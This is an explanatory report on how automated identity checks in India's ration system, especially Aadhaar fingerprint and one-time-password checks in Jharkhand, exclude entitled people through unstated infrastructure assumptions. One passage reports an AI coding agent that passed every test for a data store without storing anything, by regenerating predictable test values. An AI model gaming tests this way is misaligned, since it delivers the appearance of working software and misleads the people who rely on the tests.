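# How AI systems exclude people who lack the documents, devices and connections they assume

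## What an infrastructure assumption is and why it is a gap in the specification

An infrastructure assumption is a condition outside a computer system that a person or place must meet before the system works, such as having a document, a device, a network connection, an up-to-date record or a piece of equipment. Governments, clinics and companies require people to pass automated checks before they can receive services meant for them. A growing number of these checks are built with artificial intelligence, and every one depends on such conditions. Often nobody wrote the conditions down. People who do not meet them go without the service, even where the law entitles them to it and the software has no fault that a programmer could find.

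In an invented case, Savitri is a widow of sixty-eight who lives alone in a village in eastern India. Her ration card entitles her to five kilograms of grain a month from a government-licensed shop. The shopkeeper has a machine that checks fingerprints, but decades of field work have worn hers smooth and the machine finds no match. The machine can send a code by text message instead, but the code goes to the phone number on her identity record. That number is her son's, because he owned the only phone in the house when she enrolled. He now works nights in another state and is asleep when the code arrives. The code expires after ten minutes, and Savitri goes home without grain.

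The identity record in this story comes from Aadhaar, India's national identity system. A government body, the Unique Identification Authority of India, gives each resident who enrols a twelve-digit number and stores it with the person's name, date of birth, sex, address, photograph, fingerprints and scans of both irises. A phone number is optional. More than a billion people hold an Aadhaar number, and public programmes use it to check who is collecting grain, pensions and wages.

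Several terms from this system recur wherever automated checks control access to a benefit. *Seeding* means linking a person's identity number to their record in a benefit programme. If a clerk mistypes a digit, the person stays on the programme's list but cannot pass the check. *Authentication* is the check made at each use, when the shop's machine sends the person's number and a fingerprint, iris scan, face image or code to the central database, which returns a yes or a no. In *e-KYC* (electronic "know your customer"), an office checks a person's details against the identity database, which can return the stored name, address and photograph. A *one-time password* is the code in Savitri's story. Whoever reads it back shows that they can see messages sent to a certain phone number at that moment, which is evidence about Savitri only if she has the SIM card with her.

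### Domain assumptions, specification and requirement

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with working out what a system should do. In the 1990s two of its researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, set down a relation that describes Savitri's afternoon rather exactly. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, restate it for systems that learn from data:

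D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, the result that people want in the world. S is the specification, a description of what the system must do. D is the set of domain assumptions, statements about the world that are true, or that the designers suppose are true, whatever the system does. The symbol ⊨ means that R is true in every situation where D and S are both true.

For a food ration, R might be: every entitled person receives the full amount of grain each month. S might be: the machine releases a household's grain if the household is on the list and either a member's fingerprint matches or someone enters the code from the registered phone; otherwise it releases nothing. To get from S to R a designer needs at least these statements in D:

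1. The list contains every entitled household.
2. Each household's record carries the correct Aadhaar number of at least one member who can come to the shop.
3. That member has fingerprints the scanner can read, or can see messages to the registered phone while standing in the shop.
4. The shop has electricity and a working connection during its opening hours.
5. The shopkeeper has stock and hands over what the machine releases.

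Any entitled person's household is on the list (1), and somebody with a correctly seeded number can go to the shop (2). The machine can reach the database (4), and the fingerprint or the code passes (3). By S, the machine then releases the grain, and the shopkeeper hands it over (5). So R holds for every entitled person. Each statement supplies one step, so the argument fails if any one of them is removed.

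For Savitri, statement 3 is false. S covers that situation with the clause "otherwise it releases nothing", and the machine follows it. An auditor who compared the machine's log with the specification would find no discrepancy, even though R has failed.

The relation also distinguishes two mistakes that are easy to confuse. If statement 3 appears in no document, the written premises do not guarantee R, and a careful reader might notice the missing step. If statement 3 is written down but false, the argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to a village where everyone has readable fingerprints or a phone at hand. The term *specification gap* covers both mistakes. In each case, the requirement depends on a domain assumption that is unstated or untrue, so a system built exactly as specified still misses its requirement.

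Small failures in D add up. Suppose each of the five statements holds for 98 per cent of households. If the failures are independent, all five hold for 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent, of households, and nearly one in ten loses its grain. If all five statements fail for the same households, only 2 per cent lose their grain, but the loss falls on the same people every month. The real figure is probably somewhere between, since a household with no phone is also more likely to have an out-of-date record.

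Burkin (2023), in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, uses a textbook example in which the doors of a train must stay shut while it moves. The software can guarantee only that its door output reads "closed" whenever the measured speed is above zero. Whether the doors stay shut also depends on a speed sensor and a door motor, and software cannot make a broken sensor accurate. Burkin uses the word "assumption" only for a property that some device or person is expected to have and that the software cannot enforce. Once the assumption is written down, the engineers can ask whoever owns the sensor whether it holds. In the ration shop, the equivalent of the sensor is a phone in another state, and it is unclear who would ask whether the assumption holds there.

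Burkin's second example, a program for scheduling meetings, comes closer to a remedy. If participants answer promptly, the program can just wait for their replies. If nobody can justify assuming that they will, it needs an extra function, such as reminders. For the ration shop, the extra function would be an *override*, a way for staff to serve an entitled person when the automated check fails, such as a paper register with a witness's signature.

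Bennaceur and colleagues, who work with automatic braking, treat extreme fog as a sign that the developers had not properly specified the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. A carmaker can respond by excluding such fog from those conditions. A food programme does not have that option with people who lack phones, because the law has already defined its *entitled population*, meaning everyone the service is meant to reach, whether or not they ever appear in the system.

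### What the text leaves out

Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, which presents a tool for finding unstated conditions in software documents, give a definition in terms of sets. For a written requirement sentence R, let W(R) be all the propositions that a competent software architect would have to assume or satisfy in order to implement R correctly, and E(R) the ones the sentence states. The hidden assumptions are the remainder:

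A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

R here is a sentence in a document, so in Zave and Jackson's terms it may belong to the specification. An example is "The system shall send a one-time password to the beneficiary's registered mobile number." It covers sending a code to a number. It leaves out that the beneficiary has a registered number, that the number is still hers, that the phone has charge and signal inside the shop, that she can read the digits, and that the message arrives before the code expires. None of the words is vague, so a reviewer looking for terms like "quickly" or "user-friendly" would pass it.

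The definition has two difficulties. First, W(R) has no natural end, since a correct implementation also needs the shop not to be flooded, and a document that listed every such condition would be unreadable. Only the part of A(R) that is false for somebody in the entitled population matters, and nobody can identify that part from the text alone. Second, the definition covers what a competent architect would *need* to assume, whether or not it occurs to her, but in practice people have to compile the list, and an architect who has never shared a phone may not consider that users might share one.

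### Neighbouring faults

Savitri could have lost her grain through other kinds of failure, and they call for other repairs. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, provide a useful sorting. They describe software development as a loop in which a programmer, or an AI agent, revises a program until an evaluator such as a test suite accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements, under some model of the environment where the program will run. Three gaps can open:

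- The *requirement gap* lies between what the responsible people want and what they wrote.
- The *model gap* lies between the assumed environment and the real one.
- The *evaluation gap* appears when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks the written requirements in a situation the model does include.

Their leading example is an AI agent asked to speed up a data store. It achieved a sixfold gain and passed every test without storing anything, because the test values were predictable and the program could regenerate them on demand. Nobody had written that a store must keep whatever its users put in, which is a requirement gap. There was also a model gap, because the tests used predictable values while real users supply arbitrary ones.

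An ordinary coding error that slips past the tests belongs to the evaluation gap. If the shop's machine compared Savitri's code with the previous day's, for example, the program would violate its specification. A better test would catch the error, and a corrected program would serve her. Krentsel and colleagues note that a sound formal proof can close this gap completely for a fixed set of requirements and a fixed model. They argue that no one can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed in an open and changing world. A proof that the ration machine meets S would not help Savitri.

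Infrastructure assumptions fall mostly in the model gap, as when designers assume that villagers have a phone and they don't. They can also start in the requirement gap, when an official who wants people fed writes "the system shall authenticate every beneficiary", and the programme then counts a refusal at the machine as a success. Either gap can also appear as circumstances change. For example, a phone number that was Savitri's one year may belong to a stranger after her SIM card lapses.

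The scheme's definition of misbehaviour after release fits welfare systems badly. Krentsel and colleagues define it as behaviour that the responsible stakeholders reject. They take stakeholders to be the people with authority to judge the system, either users or delegates who speak for them. Savitri has no such authority, and if her complaint never leaves the shop, nobody with that authority will reject the system's behaviour.

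*Biased training data* is a different problem. A model learns from examples, and it does worse for people whom the examples under-represent or label wrongly. A fingerprint matcher tuned on office workers might well reject farm labourers more often, and adding more labourers' prints to the data should help. It would not fix the text-message route, which contains no learned model. *Distribution shift* means that a model receives inputs unlike the ones it learned from, as when a scanner is used in dust and sunlight instead of indoors. This is also a different problem, because a person without the phone or the card supplies no input for the model to misjudge.

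The categories overlap. As Bennaceur and colleagues point out, a system that learns depends implicitly on assumptions about its training data, so "the people who use this will resemble the people in the data" belongs to D, and both bias and shift can make it false. A clinic with only a cheap camera lacks equipment the system assumes, and its blurred pictures are also a distribution shift for the model. The overlap is closest when the missing device also collects the training data. People without phones leave no phone records, so a model trained on those records learns nothing about them. One can usually tell which fault matters most by asking whether the repair would be corrected code, more varied examples, or a way to serve people without the device.

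### The training world

The overlap comes from a shared source, the *training world*, which is the people, devices, documents and places represented in the data and tests that developers used to build a system. The term covers more than training data. Even a plain text-message system, which learns from no data, has a training world made up of the developers' own phones, the test accounts and the office network.

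Infrastructure assumptions go unnoticed because in the training world they are always true. If every person in the test had a phone, then having a phone does not vary, and no analysis of the results can reveal that it mattered. Accuracy figures have the same blind spot. They describe the people who reached the check, while the requirement concerns everyone entitled:

share of entitled people served = share who can reach the check × share of those whom it passes

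If 80 per cent of entitled people can reach a check, and it passes 99 per cent of those who do, about 79 per cent of entitled people get the service. Perfecting the check would add less than one percentage point. A developer who sees only the 99 per cent pass rate will work on that small gain and miss the 20 per cent who cannot reach the check.

People who run benefit programmes count two kinds of mistake. An *exclusion error* occurs when an entitled person does not receive a benefit, and an *inclusion error* occurs when someone who is not entitled receives one. The two can cancel out in the totals. Suppose a village has 100 entitled people, and its ration shop serves 80 of them along with 20 people who do not qualify. The shop has given out 100 rations, so its accounts balance even though 20 entitled people received nothing. Tighter identity checks are meant to reduce inclusion errors, which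 auditors can trace through payment records. An exclusion error may leave only a record of a failed authentication, or no record at all if the person never went to the shop. Measuring exclusion errors therefore requires going out and asking people, as economists did in an experiment in the ration shops of Jharkhand.

### How many people the assumptions leave out

The size of the problem depends on how often the common assumptions are false. The World Bank estimates how many people have identification, and *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026) presents the Bank's latest figures. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, counts internet users, most recently in ITU (2026). The GSMA, the association of mobile operators, counts people who go online with a mobile device, most recently in GSMA (2026).

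| What people lack | How many lack it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Official identification | About 800 million | Eichholtzer, 2024 data |
| Access to a digital ID usable online | Over 2.8 billion, of whom 1.8 billion are adults | Eichholtzer, 2024 data |
| Any use of the internet | 2 billion | ITU, 2026 |
| Use of mobile internet | More than 3.4 billion | GSMA, 2026 |
| An internet-enabled device, among people with mobile broadband coverage | More than 1.5 billion | Inferred from GSMA, 2026 |

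The ITU total is higher than the GSMA total because ITU counts everyone who uses the internet in any way (6.3 billion people), while GSMA counts only those who use mobile internet on their own device (4.8 billion). The difference, roughly 1.5 billion, would be people who borrow or share a phone or go online by other means. The GSMA figure is more relevant to a system that sends a code to a personal phone. Neither body's release gives a world count of people without a smartphone, so the last row of the table gives only a minimum. It is based on GSMA's finding that 3.1 billion people live within reach of mobile broadband but do not use it, and that most of them own no internet-enabled device.

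The digital ID figure also understates the shortage. The World Bank measures access by whether a country offers people such an ID, not whether they have one. Its *Global progress in identification* reports that, in the surveyed countries that offer one, about 32 per cent of adults said they owned an online digital ID and 23 per cent said they had used it.

In world averages, internet use differs far more between rich and poor countries than between men and women. ITU puts it at 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones, a gap of 61 points. The gap is 19 points between urban and rural areas (82 against 63 per cent) and 5 points between men and women (79 against 74 per cent). Among people aged ten and over, more than 95 per cent own a mobile phone of some kind in rich countries, compared with 57 per cent in the poorest. Lack of coverage explains little of this.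 In Africa, mobile broadband reaches 92 per cent of the population, but 28 per cent use mobile internet on their own device (Telecompaper, *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*, 2026).

World averages hide how much less access women have in particular regions. In low- and middle-income countries, 810 million women do not use mobile internet, compared with 595 million men, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). Women there are 12 per cent less likely than men to use it, and the gap widens to 26 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa and 25 per cent in South Asia, according to TechTrendsKE's *810 Million Women Still Offline as Mobile Gender Gap Persists, GSMA Warns* (2026). The gap in smartphone ownership is 13 per cent, which means about 210 million fewer women than men own one. GSMA estimates that about 383 million women in these countries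 owned no phone of any kind in 2025.

People without identification are concentrated in similar places. More than half of the 800 million people who lack it are children whose births were never registered. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) reports that over 85 per cent of the 800 million live in low- or lower-middle-income countries, and 412 million live in Sub-Saharan Africa. In nine countries, eight of them in that region, the gap in ID ownership between men and women exceeds five percentage points; in Niger it exceeds twenty. An earlier World Bank edition, with data from 2021, found that adults in low-income countries were less likely to have an ID if they were under 25, had little schooling, were out of work, lived in the countryside or were among the poorest 40 per cent.

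Some of these numbers are improving. The count of people without identification has fallen from over a billion in 2017, and ITU's count of people offline fell by about 100 million in the past year. Phones, however, may be getting less affordable. GSMA calculates that at the end of 2025 an entry-level internet-enabled handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 per cent of an average month's income, and 76 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa. Prices have risen since, because demand for AI data centres has pushed up the cost of memory chips.

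The shortages also cause one another. In the countries with the widest gaps, 42 per cent of women without an ID told surveyors that they lacked the documents needed to apply for one, and getting those documents often requires an ID. Women's World Banking adds that 155 countries require an ID to register a SIM card, and the World Bank found that about 41 per cent of adults without an ID cannot buy a SIM card. So when a designer offers a text message to people who cannot prove their identity by other means, unusually few of those people have phones.

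## Fingerprint checks in the ration shops of Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain to poor households through more than 527,000 licensed shops. It is the country's largest welfare programme and costs about 1 per cent of GDP. The National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles each member of an eligible household to five kilograms a month. In 2016, when the events described here began, these shops sold wheat for two rupees a kilogram and rice for three, 80 to 90 per cent below market prices. A dealer could therefore profit by selling the grain on the open market instead. Economists use *leakage* to mean the part of a government benefit that does not reach its beneficiaries. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera estimated that 42 per cent of the system's grain leaked in 2011–12, and 44 per cent in Jharkhand, a poor state in the east.

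In August 2016 Jharkhand's government began putting fingerprint machines in its ration shops to reduce leakage. It let three economists choose at random which areas got the machines early. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) report how the checks affected leakage and the people meant to receive the grain.

### What had to work in the shop

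Under the old system, a member of the household took a paper ration card to one assigned shop, and the dealer wrote the sale in a ledger that auditors seldom opened. Neighbours often collected rations for each other. With the new machine, the dealer typed in the card number, and the screen listed the household members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the card. The dealer selected the person at the counter. That person had three tries at the fingerprint check and could then ask for a one-time password. Members whose numbers were not linked did not appear on the screen, so they could not use the fingerprint check or the password.

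Six things had to work before a household could collect its grain. Figures from Muralidharan and colleagues give a rough idea of how reliably each one worked.

| Condition | Situation in Jharkhand |
|---|---|
| A household member has an Aadhaar number | 93% of residents had one at the end of 2017 |
| The ration card is seeded with that number | 77% of cards in the areas that went first had at least one number in May 2016, and 94.5% in October |
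| The shop has a working reader | 91% of households in those areas reported fingerprint checks at their shop in early 2017 |
| The reader has a connection | 81% of shops needed one for every sale, 4% used one when they could get it, and 15% needed none in the shop |
| The reader recognises the finger, or a code reaches the phone | Rural areas had 40 phone connections per 100 people |
| The dealer hands over the full ration | In shops still without machines, 20% of the value sent out did not reach households |

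Households had to do the seeding at a special camp or a government office. Dealers were not involved, so a person rejected by the machine could not fix the problem at the shop counter.

The state had anticipated poor reception and supplied the affected places with offline devices, which stored the fingerprint and the sale for the dealer to upload later but did not check the fingerprint on the spot. Most shops still needed every part of the system to work at once. In r.i.c.e.'s *Aadhaar, biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand*, Nazar Khalid, a researcher on rural health and welfare, describes the checks as relying on the "simultaneous functioning of undependable technologies".

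### The experiment

The researchers randomly chose ten districts from 17 with 15.1 million ration beneficiaries. Within the ten, they randomised 132 sub-districts, called blocks, each with about 73 shops and 96,000 people. Shops in 87 blocks got machines from August 2016, and shops in the other 45 got them the following April and May. In early 2017, the researchers could therefore compare blocks that had machines with blocks that, through random assignment, did not yet have them.

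Surveyors followed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries, interviewing them before the rollout and trying to reach them three more times during 2017. They took the names from the government's list of ration cards and went to people's homes, so the panel included people who never came to the shop. The researchers then matched the answers to official records of what the state had sent to each shop. They valued a household's ration as

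value = sum over goods of quantity × (market price − ration price)

and leakage as the value sent out minus the value received. Earlier claims that Aadhaar had saved money mostly rested on government spending alone, which falls equally when a thief loses his cut and when a widow loses her grain.

In the blocks still without machines, the average household was entitled to goods worth 595 rupees a month. The state sent out 579 rupees' worth, and households received 463. The 15 per cent of households that got nothing in a given month accounted for most of the missing fifth. The surveyors found and interviewed 97 per cent of the households on their list and could confirm only 1.5 per cent as "ghosts", households that do not exist but have cards in their names. Officials tended to suspect ghosts, which an identity check is good at removing. Among the real households that never collected, 1 per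 cent said they had not tried because they did not need the grain. The others had tried and failed, or had expected to fail.

On average, the machines changed little. The value households received fell by 1.2 rupees a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 25 rupees to a gain of 23. Leakage did not fall, and the state spent about 2 per cent more on goods. The researchers found no clear change in grain quality, market prices or how well people ate.

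Collecting the ration cost a household in the comparison blocks 41 rupees a month in fares and lost working time, and the machines added 7 rupees, or 17 per cent. Wasted trips to the shop doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month. Households also lost some freedom to send whoever could be spared from work, because the machine had to recognise the person who went. The machines cost the government a further 6 rupees per card per month.

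### Who lost their grain

Even when the average change is near zero, a small group can lose everything. The share of households receiving nothing in a given month was 2.4 percentage points higher in the blocks with machines. The evidence is moderate (p < 0.1, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in ten). If the same increase occurred across the blocks with machines and the seven of the 17 districts that the draw had left out, where shops also got machines, nearly 300,000 people lost their rations because of the fingerprint requirement.

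The harm is much clearer among the 23 per cent of households whose ration cards had no linked Aadhaar number when the rollout began. The value they received fell by 49 rupees a month, or 12.6 per cent of what similar households got without machines, and their chance of receiving anything fell by 10 percentage points. These households were poorer and less educated than others. Across all households, the 10-point fall comes to 2.3 points, almost all of the average effect. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that the lack of a linked number was the main cause of exclusion.

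Their figures do not rule out other causes. Among households with a seeded number, the estimated chance of receiving anything also fell, by 2.3 percentage points, but the standard error was 1.5, so the true effect could well be zero. The experiment was too small to show whether people with the right paperwork were losing grain because of worn fingertips or failed scanners. Drèze believed they were. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, he told reporters in 2016–17 that machines often failed to recognise the fingerprints of people who held Aadhaar numbers.

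In the experiment, the machines did no more harm at shops where the mobile signal was weak, or where devices had to be online. Surveyors measured the signal of the four main networks at each shop. Offline devices probably explain part of this result, because they removed the need for a connection in the places least likely to have one. The comparison between types of device is less secure than the main results, since the state assigned devices according to reception, not at random. Still, weak networks did little visible damage, though many observers had expected them to be the main problem in rural Jharkhand and the state had planned for them. Seeding did far more damage, even though officials could have checked their own database for cards that lacked a number.

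A household could also lose its place on the list if its card was unseeded. Between October 2016 and May 2018 the state deleted 144,161 ration cards in the study area, 6 per cent of the total and three times the proportion it had removed in the previous two years. It deleted 36 per cent of unseeded cards and 2 per cent of seeded ones, though this comparison is descriptive and not based on random assignment. Unseeded cards were more likely to belong to ghosts, but ghosts were so rare that 88 per cent of the deleted cards belonged to real households. IndiaSpend's *In India's Second Poorest State, Govt Efforts To Curb Hunger Are Failing* describes Bhagiya Birjia, a farm labourer in the state who shared her monthly ration of 35 kilograms with seven members of her brother's family because they had no ration card.

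### Reconciliation

The machines also gave the state something it had never had, a timely record of how much grain each dealer handed out. Until then it had sent every shop the full entitlement each month, whatever was left over from the month before. In July 2017 it began to *reconcile* deliveries of rice and wheat with the machines' records:

grain sent = grain needed to meet people's claims − grain the dealer should still have in stock

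Suppose a shop needs 100 sacks a month, and the dealer gives 85 to customers and sells 15 on the side. After eight months the records show 8 × 15 = 120 sacks in stock. The state therefore sends nothing in the ninth month and expects the dealer to serve everyone from this stock, which he has already sold. He would have to buy grain with his own money to replace it, and the researchers heard of no dealer who did.

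Dealers seem to have expected this. Even before July, those in the early blocks reported profits 18 per cent lower than dealers elsewhere did. Their estimates of the bribe a newcomer would have to pay for a shop licence were also 72 per cent lower, though only a minority would answer that question.

Reconciliation started everywhere in the same month, so there was no unaffected area to compare against. Muralidharan and colleagues instead estimated its effect from the break in the trend. As a check, they looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, and found no comparable drop in deliveries. They could also compare shops by the length of their records, because dealers in the early blocks had to account for eleven months of sales and dealers in the late blocks for two.

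| | Early blocks (11 months of records) | Late blocks (2 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value sent out, July 2017 | 37% | 19% |
| Part of that fall that was reduced leakage | 66% | 78% |
| Part that came out of people's rations | 34% | 22% |
| Average fall, July to October 2017 | 17% | 9% |
| Part that was reduced leakage | 51% | 66% |
| Part that came out of people's rations | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in share of beneficiaries receiving nothing, July | 13 points | 4.3 points |

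The drop in deliveries was a saving of 37 per cent, but a third of July's saving in the early blocks was food that entitled people did not get. Over the four months the proportion was nearly half, because deliveries recovered faster than what households received. Officials often presented the drop in deliveries as a drop in corruption.

In July 2017, between 1.2 and 1.7 million more people went without rations than before, depending on when districts outside the study got their machines. The state suspended reconciliation after four months and brought it back the following year. Including those who had already lost out because of the fingerprint checks, 1.5 to 2 million people lost access at some point. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) give the same total in the journal version of *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*.

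Much of this loss may have been avoidable. The average shop in the early blocks entered July with 7,715 kilograms of undistributed grain on its record, compared with 3,346 in the late blocks. Because the draw had decided which shops had longer records, the researchers could use this difference to estimate what would have happened if every dealer had started from zero. In this "clean slate" estimate, the state sends out 59 rupees less per card each month, households lose nothing, and leakage falls by 77 per cent. The estimate assumes that having a machine for longer affected the results only by changing the stock on the record. It also extrapolates to a starting balance of zero, which few shops had, although 15 per cent were close to it.

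### The technology or the transition

Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the harm on the way Jharkhand's government managed the change. It made fingerprints compulsory within months and provided no working override. As evidence, they cite their own trial in Andhra Pradesh, a state in the south-east, where the government introduced biometric Smartcards for paying public-works wages and other benefits in cash. The rollout took several years, and staff could pay by hand people who had no card or whose check failed. Two years in, fewer than half of payments used biometrics. Leakage fell and beneficiaries were no worse off. Of those surveyed, 93 per cent viewed the scheme favourably, compared with 44 per cent for the machines in Jharkhand.

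The two states differed in other ways too. Andhra Pradesh was handing out cash, and much of its leakage was payments to people who did not exist or had done no work, which an identity check can catch. In Jharkhand, the victims of leakage were typically real people who had come to the shop. Andhra Pradesh also passed the money it recovered on to beneficiaries, while Jharkhand aimed to spend less. The comparison makes it likely that overrides and a slow start protect people, but it does not show how much of the difference in outcomes they explain.

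Drèze, Khera and two colleagues had surveyed Jharkhand in 2017 and described the fingerprint checks as "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues accept that description of the checks on their own but disagree about what reconciliation added. The two groups debated the issue on the Ideas for India website, in an exchange titled *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. In a rejoinder, Drèze, Khera and Anmol Somanchi argued that a reform lasting four months did not change the diagnosis, and they doubted that the technology suited rural Jharkhand at all. Muralidharan et al. defended their methods and pointed out that their critics did not dispute most of the findings. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi replied again in November 2020.

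One way to tell the two explanations apart is to see whether the harm lasts. Harm caused by the transition should fade once nearly every card is seeded and dealers no longer have old stocks to account for. If the technology was to blame, people with seeded cards should go on losing grain.

The clean-slate estimate supports the first view. So does the spread of seeding, which passed 99 per cent by May 2018, although deleting unseeded cards will have raised that percentage without helping anyone. But Khalid, in *Aadhaar, Biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand*, found that a significant fraction of cardholders in Ranchi district, which includes the state capital, still could not buy their rations a year after fingerprints became compulsory there in August 2016. Ranchi had started too early to be in the experiment, so this is separate evidence. However, August 2017 was the second month of reconciliation,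 and some of those people may have gone without rations because the shop had no stock rather than because their fingerprint scan failed.

By these estimates, the transition to fingerprint checks caused most of the loss of access. Of the 1.5 to 2 million people who lost access, more than a million lost it when the state cut dealers' new supplies to account for grain they no longer had. Most of the others seem to have lost it because their ration cards had no linked Aadhaar number. But Drèze and colleagues are right that some people's fingerprints will always fail, which better management would not fix. These people need another way to get food every month for as long as the shops use the machines.

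### What the machines' records miss

The machines record every failed attempt, and their logs are the easiest way to find out how many people fail. Singh and Chhatre (2019), in *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*, studied the logs of that state's ration shops for 1 to 16 December 2017. Of the 3.77 million ration cards on which people tried to authenticate, 94,030 failed, a rate of 2.5 per cent. Two districts had rates above 5 per cent. About 92 per cent of failures were biometric mismatches, meaning the fingerprint did not match the one on file. The error message does not show whether the cause was a worn finger, a dirty scanner or a poor enrolment. Singh and Chhatre suggest testing every beneficiary once to find which finger scans best.

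That 2.5 per cent is close to the 2.4-point rise in Jharkhand households receiving nothing only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The logs count failed checks among people who reached the scanner, while the survey counts households that got no food for any reason, including those that never went to the shop. The unseeded households in Jharkhand, which lost the most, produced no failed checks because their members did not appear on the screen. Almost all the failures in the Andhra Pradesh logs are fingerprint failures, which the Jharkhand survey could barely detect.

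Logs can also overstate exclusion, because a person whose fingerprint check fails may still get grain through an override. Andhra Pradesh had several kinds of override. A study of its Krishna district, which Muralidharan and colleagues cite, found that few people had lost rations because of Aadhaar and attributed this to the overrides.

A successful check does not guarantee a full ration either. Muralidharan and colleagues compared the machines' records for individual households with the survey answers and found that households had systematically "signed" with a fingerprint for more grain than they said they received. Under reconciliation, dealers and households both had a reason to overstate the sale, since a larger recorded sale brought more grain to the shop the next month. Khera's team asked households how much grain they got in May 2017 and how much they got before the machines came.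 Most gave the same figure for both, The Wire reported, and Khera concluded that dealers were still taking their usual cut.

Household surveys are also limited, because people may not know why they got nothing. A large survey from 2017–18 by the research firm IDinsight found that people lost rations far more often for reasons unrelated to Aadhaar, such as a dealer having no stock, than for reasons related to it. This is consistent with the experiment, where 15 per cent of households received nothing even without machines. Even a perfect fingerprint reader would therefore have left most of the exclusion in place. Outsiders can seldom check any of this against official data. *Aadhaar Failures*, an article in the *Economic and Political Weekly*, describes the government as reluctant to release its figures.

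### Overrides in law and in the shop

In September 2018, India's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that the government could require an Aadhaar number for welfare benefits. Muralidharan and colleagues note that the ruling also required governments to provide overrides so that this condition would not exclude people. In requirements engineering terms, the judges accepted that some domain assumptions would be false for some people and ordered an extra function for those people.

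Written rules already provided alternatives to the fingerprint check. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 requires agencies to offer another means of identification to anyone who has not been given an Aadhaar number, but that clause does not help a person who has a number and whose fingerprint fails the check. The Unique Identification Authority addressed such cases in a circular of October 2017, which tells shops to try authenticating another family member, an iris scan or a one-time password. If those fail, the shop is to supply the ration on the strength of the Aadhaar card and record the case in a register.

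Each of these alternatives has its own requirement. The password needs a phone, and rural Jharkhand had 40 phone connections for every 100 people. An iris scan needs a scanner, and a widow who lives alone has no other family member to send. The register needs only paper, but it depends on the dealer, who has little to gain from using it. If the state credits him only with sales that the machine has confirmed, any grain he gives out by hand will look like grain he still has. If the state accepts handwritten entries, a dishonest dealer can invent them, which is the fraud the machines were supposed to stop. Someone the dealer refuses can complain, but Muralidharan and colleagues describe the official complaint channels as little used and widely seen as ineffective.

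Other designs would require fewer checks at the ration shops. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest checking the list of beneficiaries from time to time instead of checking every sale. Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India, once planned a similar system, but the state government backed out just before the launch. According to Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn’t exclude*, households would have given their fingerprints once a year to an agency with no ties to the ration shops, and received bar-coded coupons to spend there. The agency's commission would have risen with the number of people it served, giving it a reason to help people whose fingerprints were hard to read.

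Muralidharan and colleagues also propose that governments regularly telephone a random sample of beneficiaries to ask whether they got their food. These calls would be cheap, and would probably have revealed the losses of July 2017 within weeks. They would not reach households without a phone, so somebody would still need to visit a few of those households.

### The requirement in late 2026

Eight years after the ruling, the central government is again using Aadhaar to clear the ration lists. It planned to disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October 2026 and gave their holders three months to reactivate them through e-KYC (Hindustan Times, *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October*, 2026). The first phase covers cards unused for six months, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). By late October at least one state government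 wanted more time for e-KYC, judging by Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026).

Some of the 15.8 million cards will belong to people who have died, moved away or stopped needing cheap grain. But a household that the machine repeatedly failed to verify would also have six months without a purchase on its record. In Jharkhand in 2017, nearly all the households that never collected their grain were real and wanted it. To get back on the list, people must pass another check against the same identity database, which is hardest for those who have already had problems with it.

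Since 1 October, a similar rule has required households to pass a biometric Aadhaar check before they can buy subsidised cooking gas refills, according to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). The rule is less demanding than the ration shop checks, because one successful check is enough and customers can do it at home when the cylinder arrives, at a distributor's showroom or through a phone app. By 19 September, 89.9 per cent of 274.3 million customers had done so, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG Subsidy* (2026), which left about 28 million who had not. Customers who opt out can still buy gas at the market price, and households that try the check and fail must also pay that price unless their distributor makes an exception. The rule raises doubts about how voluntary Aadhaar still is, and Burt (2026) concludes in *Aadhaar biometrics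 rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* that it is effectively compulsory.

While these rules were taking effect, a minister proposed to stop relying on Aadhaar. On 30 October Rajiv Ranjan Singh, who is responsible for village councils, told a workshop in Delhi that anyone could get an Aadhaar card made within five minutes. He wanted welfare schemes to identify people by biometrics and their voter card number. After protests, he said on 6 November that the voter card would supplement Aadhaar, and by 16 November nobody had reported a formal order. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026), which opposes the plan, gives this account and quotes E.A.S. Sarma, a former senior finance ministry official who thinks the plan violates the Aadhaar Act.

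Requiring both Aadhaar and a voter card would add a condition to the six that a ration household already has to meet, and many people would fail it. Any resident, including a child, can get Aadhaar, but only adult citizens can hold a voter card, and each card is tied to a single constituency. A nationwide revision of the electoral roll has also removed about 130 million names, by Governance Now's count, many of them belonging to women, Muslims and poor people.

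## Face recognition in India's nutrition programme

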